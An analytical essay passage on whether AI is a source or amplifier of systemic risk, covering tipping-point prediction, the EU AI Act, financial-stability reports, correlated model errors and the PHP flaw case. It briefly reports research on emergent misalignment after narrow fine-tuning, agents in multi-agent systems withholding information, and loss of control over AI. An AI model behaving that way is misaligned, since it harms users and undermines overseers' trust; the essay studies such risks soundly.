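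Liu and Renn reply that models are less prone to such errors if their causal structure is fixed in advance from knowledge of the physical world, because that knowledge stays valid when conditions change, as in a warmer climate. This approach works well in the equation. Suppose the analysts know that the system follows a rule of the form dx/dt = r + bx − cx³, but do not know b and c. At rest the right-hand side is zero, so the observation x = −1 at r = 0 means that b and c are equal. The observation x = −0.88 at r = 0.2 then means that both are about 1. From the same calm data, the analysts can calculate that the system will tip at about r = 0.385 and settle near x = 1.16 at r = 0.4.

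Even then, small errors matter. If b is right but the estimate of c is 10 percent too low, the predicted threshold rises to about 0.41. At r = 0.39, the analysts would think the system was still below the threshold, although it had already tipped.

Liu and Renn's reply is too broad because it covers all the methods they list, "including the use of AI". A climate model contains physical laws, and engineers can build such laws into an AI system, but a neural network that learns only from past data has no causal structure fixed in advance. For a bank run or a revolution, nobody knows what form the equation should take.

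However, they are too pessimistic about what machine learning can do with data from before a tipping point. The models in the table used only resting states. Real data also show how a system moves after small disturbances, which contains information about its structure. In the equation, a small disturbance takes about ten times as long to fade at r = 0.38 as at r = 0. A model that tracks recovery times could warn of the tipping point while x still looks normal.

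In *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*, Patel (2022) found machine learning "surprisingly effective" at predicting behaviour outside its training data, even for noisy and chaotic systems. It failed when it had to extrapolate too far, but combining it with a scientific model could then give useful predictions, even where neither worked alone. This supports Liu and Renn's point about causal knowledge and suggests that such knowledge can help even when it is incomplete.

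In *Extrapolating tipping points and simulating non-stationary dynamics of complex systems*, Köglmayr and Räth (2023) trained an algorithm on data recorded under constant conditions, without needing a scientific model. The algorithm extrapolated to the tipping point and simulated what came after. It fits a formula to combinations of a system's recent values, so it can in effect learn a rule like the one above from the data.

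A newer approach gets around the shortage of real examples by using artificial ones. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) presents TipPFN, a model trained on many artificial systems that tip in different ways. Given a short, noisy series of measurements from a new system, TipPFN estimates how close that system is to tipping. It performed well on types of tipping absent from its training, and on real-world systems. So a forecaster no longer needs to have seen a particular system tip, provided it behaves enough like the artificial ones.

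That condition is harder to meet in finance and politics, because governments can change the rules during a crisis and nobody may have measured the pressure that matters. Liu and Renn's warning therefore applies most strongly to a model that learns from one calm period in one society, and much less to models of physical systems with good measurements.

In another chapter of the academy volume, Isabella Hermann and Günter Stock describe an automation paradox. Automated systems are usually safer than people, but people have to step in when something goes wrong, and by then they may be out of practice. They give the example of airline pilots, whose navigation and fault-finding skills can decline as the autopilot does more. Crisis managers who had relied on a good forecasting model for years could be similarly out of practice when it failed at a tipping point.

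One partial remedy is to tell them in advance where the model is likely to fail. *The Risks of Better Risk Radars* (2026), a paper for the European conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, proposes that every AI risk model come with a standard document listing its blind spots and known questionable behaviour. For the two models in the table, the most important entry would be that neither had data above r = 0.3.

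### Does Renn call AI a systemic risk?

Renn treats AI as a possible source of systemic risk in one place, the engineering passage in section 3.2 of his 2025 review with Liu, where they count disruptions within AI systems among technological systemic risks. Liu and Renn do not call AI an amplifier of risks that begin elsewhere, and Schweizer and Renn call it neither a source nor an amplifier in the academy chapter. On page 53 of the academy volume, Schweizer and Renn do warn of *Verstärkungseffekte*, or amplifying effects, but they mean effects that arise while an AI system is being trained without human guidance. Liu and Renn's table of definitions includes one by Nate Hagens that counts "automation and AI" among the stressors behind the polycrisis, but they do not comment on it.

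The introduction to the review is less specific than the engineering passage. Liu and Renn attribute growing systemic and existential risks to decades of globalisation, digitalisation and political segmentation. They do not conclude that AI contributes to these risks. That is a reasonable inference, since AI is part of digitalisation, but most digitalisation over those decades did not involve AI.

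About seven weeks after the journal accepted the review, Renn gave an overview of systemic risks in a lecture at the Catholic academy in Hohenheim, *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?* (Renn, 2025). He listed climate change, the loss of biodiversity, corruption, revived imperial power, political polarisation, the international justice gap, radicalisation and threats to cultural identity. The list included no digital risks, and AI does not appear in the slides. He may have mentioned it aloud, but he evidently did not consider it one of the main examples.

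Other people have argued more fully that AI creates or worsens systemic risk. In *Systemic risk from AI during a polycrisis*, Küsters argues that AI systems that detect card fraud, model the climate or decide where to send police may fail in a crisis because they learned mostly from data gathered in fairly stable times. Liu and Renn noticed the same weakness in machine learning. Küsters regards it as an underestimated systemic risk and wants the EU to adjust its data rules. *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* argues more broadly that AI intensifies arms races and dependence on existing infrastructure but may also help to counteract the polycrisis.

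## Whether AI is a source and amplifier of systemic risk

European lawmakers, advisers to financial regulators and academic researchers have all linked AI to systemic risk, but they disagree about its source. The lawmakers attribute it to the most capable models, the advisers to how financial firms use AI, and the researchers to the connections between models, online platforms and institutions.

### The most capable models

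The EU AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers kept this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026.

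Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

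There are good reasons to start with the model. Regulators can count training computation before anyone has built a product on the model, when nobody can yet map its connections. The provider is also best placed to correct a fault for every user at once. And some capabilities could do enormous harm in the hands of a few people. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for providers specifies four such dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. The code also lists compounding effects and difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that contribute to systemic risk, which brings it closer to Renn's concept than the Act's definition is.

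The computing threshold is harder to defend. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) report that training computation grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Even at the lower rate, it increases 64-fold in three years, so a threshold that picked out the leading models in 2023 soon covers many ordinary ones. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission can change the threshold but had not then committed to doing so.

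Hacker and colleagues see the opposite problem in the phrase "most advanced". A model can lose its classification because a better one has come out, even if as many organisations rely on it as before.

### Known weaknesses in finance

The European Systemic Risk Board watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. In a December 2025 report for its scientific committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, start from five weaknesses that economists already know:

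- Banks lend for years but owe depositors money on demand.
- Many firms are exposed to the same shock.
- Firms depend on one another.
- Some services have hardly any alternative suppliers.
- Debt magnifies booms and busts.

They then ask how 11 features of AI could make these weaknesses worse, and single out five.

| Feature of AI | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hard to monitor | Supervisors discover only in a crisis how exposed firms are to one another |
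| Few providers | A fault at one provider hits many firms, which cannot quickly switch |
| Similar models | Investors react to bad news in the same way and sell together |
| Too much trust | Firms take bigger risks after good results, then abandon the AI when they find an error |
| Speed | Losses spread before anyone can stop the process |

The point about trust comes closest to Renn's idea of pressure building slowly beneath a stable surface. Cecchetti and colleagues review earlier experiments and report that people are slow to trust algorithms but then tend to follow them blindly, and that they forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's. Trust could therefore build up for years and disappear in a day, much as depositors ignore their bank's health until a rumour starts a bank run.

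The report carefully describes what could happen, but it doesn't measure how likely or how large the risks are. The authors call their list speculative and stress that the risks come from how companies and societies choose to use AI and are not inherent to it. To illustrate the risk of relying on too few suppliers, they cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (not 2025, as they write), but that failure had nothing to do with AI. Finance was already fairly uniform, since four suppliers of risk management software have more than half the market.

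AI could also calm markets. VoxEU's *AI financial crises* argues that the effect depends on factors such as the goals people give it and how severe the shock is. The column still predicts more intense crises, because stress that once took days or weeks to build can now develop in minutes or hours.

### Connections between models, platforms and institutions

Hacker and colleagues think the Act looks for systemic risk in the wrong place. For decades, finance researchers have focused more on how institutions affect one another than on the properties of any single institution when studying systemic risk. For AI, Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria: how large the harm is, whether it exceeds the sum of the harm to individuals, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether it can cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

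They look for such harm in four settings. Many organisations may rely on one model, or on several models that fail in the same way. A company may build a model into a large platform, as with Grok on X, where the model produced sexualised images of people without their consent on a large scale. An institution may also build AI into its decisions, as when police forces use biased historical data to decide where to send officers.

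Kolt and colleagues emphasise feedback more. An algorithm that predicts house prices can influence those prices, which then become the data for its next prediction. A power cut can bring down the internet, which causes further power cuts. If AI controlled the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on, a failure in either the AI or the water supply could disrupt the other, which would worsen the original failure.

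Kolt and colleagues criticize the Act's definition for largely ignoring cascades. The criticism is somewhat too strong, because they quote the definition without its last words, which are about spreading across the value chain. But those words only describe a fault that passes from a model to the products built on it, and do not cover a loop in which the damage returns to where it began.

Hacker and colleagues follow Renn most closely. They cite his 2018 paper with Lucas and the 2022 article with Schweizer and others, and they reprint the 2022 definition in an appendix. Neither Cecchetti and colleagues nor Kolt and colleagues cite him, although Kolt and colleagues use much of the same physics, including sudden transitions like the freezing of water. Hacker and colleagues are less strict than Renn in one important respect, because none of their four criteria requires a tipping point.

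### An illustration with 100 banks

Connections between banks can make mass failure much more likely even if the expected number of failures stays the same. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance that ten or more fail is about 8 in 100 million. If they instead fail only when an AI model they all rely on fails, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail together.

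The shared model would usually look safer. At least one bank fails in about 63 percent of years if the banks are independent, but in only 1 percent if they share the model. Supervisors who judge by experience would therefore usually see nothing to correct.

This is shared exposure, not a tipping point, because the number of failures equals the number of banks that use the model, and no bank's failure makes another's more likely. Forced sales would create a tipping point. Suppose each failed bank has to sell its assets quickly, which costs every other bank 0.1 percent of its assets, and a bank fails once it has lost 1 percent. If nine banks fail, the others survive, but if ten fail, the remaining 90 fail too.

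Having more models limits the damage when there are no forced sales, but can make total collapse more frequent when there are. If five independent models serve 20 banks each, at least one model fails in about 4.9 percent of years. Without forced sales, usually only 20 banks fail with it. With forced sales, 20 failures are well past the threshold of ten, so all 100 banks fail, almost five times as often as with a single model. Regulators therefore need to know roughly how many failures the rest of the system can absorb, as well as how many AI providers there are.

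### How well AI fits Renn's properties

AI connects organisations that may have no direct dealings with one another, and different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even across providers.

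So the five models in the bank example would probably not be independent. If half of each model's 1 percent came from a flaw common to all five, all 100 banks would fail together in about 0.5 percent of years, even without forced sales. Wrong answers in a test are weak evidence about bank failures, since staff may catch an error and not every error costs money. The study supports the worry about similar models but doesn't show how much damage to expect.

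Small changes to an AI model can also have disproportionately large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code. A company that adapts a model for one narrow task could therefore change the model's behaviour on other tasks without noticing.

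There is less evidence of tipping points. Kolt and colleagues point to sudden jumps in ability, such as when OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, after earlier models had solved 2 percent. But this is a difference between one product and its predecessors, not evidence about whether a market or a power grid could shift abruptly into a worse state.

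A laboratory experiment comes closer. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put AI agents into groups of 24 to 200, paired them at random and rewarded them when both chose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet the groups settled on a common name. The researchers then added agents that always chose another name, and once this minority was large enough, the whole group switched. Groups also came to favour certain names even when single agents had no preference, a bias that testing agents one at a time would have missed. The experiment shows that groups of AI agents can tip, but the outcome had no consequences outside the experiment, and the researchers chose a game in which groups of people are also known to tip.

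In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records from seven systems whose agents did practical work, such as writing software, and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some arose between agents, when one withheld information or ignored another's input. These failures ruined the task, but the study was not designed to show whether they would spread further. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* considers wider effects through scenarios, which can show what to look for but not how often it happens.

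AI clearly crosses borders. Cecchetti and colleagues note that thousands of companies use models from a very small number of providers, most of them outside the EU. Spillover in Renn's sense requires more than crossing borders. Cecchetti and colleagues describe how the failure of an AI that runs a power grid could stop digital payments, but this example is also hypothetical.

Renn's last property is chance, by which he means a small accident that decides which way a whole system goes, like the last dealings before Lehman Brothers failed. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, but this matters little by itself, because many of the errors would cancel out if 100 banks received slightly different forecasts. None of these studies measures such accidents involving AI already in use.

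### The PHP flaws as a test of amplification

AI amplifies a systemic risk if it makes a danger that began elsewhere larger or faster. A recent case is PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

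News of the vulnerability leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit it before it was fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

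The flaws were in PHP, which many websites relied on long before anyone could audit code with a language model, so AI was not the source of this risk. Whether AI amplified it depends on what would have happened without the audits. The audits prevented something worse if criminals would have found the flaws first. If nobody would have found them for years, the audits created an emergency, although they also led to the repair.

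Part of the disruption came from site owners who restricted access as a precaution, and they hurried partly because they feared attackers with AI. Renn and his colleagues have long argued that people's reactions can change a risk, and here the reaction may also have kept the number of attacks down. The case is therefore decent evidence that AI can speed up a crisis in shared software but weak evidence that it increases the damage, and five days is a short time in which to judge. A proper test would compare how soon these attacks began and how many sites they hit with the same measures for equally serious flaws from before such AI tools existed.

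### What evidence would settle the disagreements

If capability matters most, the worst incidents should come from the newest models, even when few organisations depend on them. Older models built into many companies' services should cause just as much harm if connections matter most. To find out which matters more, regulators would need incident records that include how capable the model was and how many organisations relied on it. Researchers could also test the same model alone and in a group, as in the naming experiment.

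Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to impose duties only on providers of the largest models, such as sparing small firms, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it appears. They object to a definition that implies no other model can pose a systemic risk.

The evidence so far favours the view that AI worsens old risks rather than creating new ones, at least in finance. Cecchetti and colleagues linked all 11 features of AI to weaknesses that economists already knew about. Economists could test this further by checking whether firms that adopt the same model trade more alike than they did when they shared only textbooks and software. A risk would be new if it had no counterpart among people or older programs, for example if AI agents settled on a harmful joint strategy that no human trader could have carried out. The distinction matters for policy because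 Cecchetti and colleagues think existing tools, such as capital requirements and automatic trading halts, will largely suffice if regulators refine them, which is much less certain if AI causes harm through a new mechanism.

The last disagreement is about whether "systemic" means anything more than "large-scale". In 2024 Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 papers for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and identified 13 categories of risk, from environmental harm and discrimination to loss of control, and 50 sources of risk. Hacker and colleagues also use the term broadly, counting discrimination, environmental damage and, in general, false statements by AI as systemic.

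A study they cite on false statements found error rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, and the figures measure only how common the errors were. A million unrelated false answers are a large-scale problem, which becomes systemic if the harm grows faster than the number of errors, reaches people who never used AI, or continues after the errors stop. Discrimination in hiring could be systemic if every employer uses the same model, because a wrongly rejected applicant would then lose the usual remedy of applying elsewhere.

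Researchers could check each of these conditions. For example, they could measure how much people trust genuine evidence in court before, during and after a wave of AI-generated falsehoods. If trust recovers as quickly as it fell, the risk is better described as "large-scale" than "systemic".
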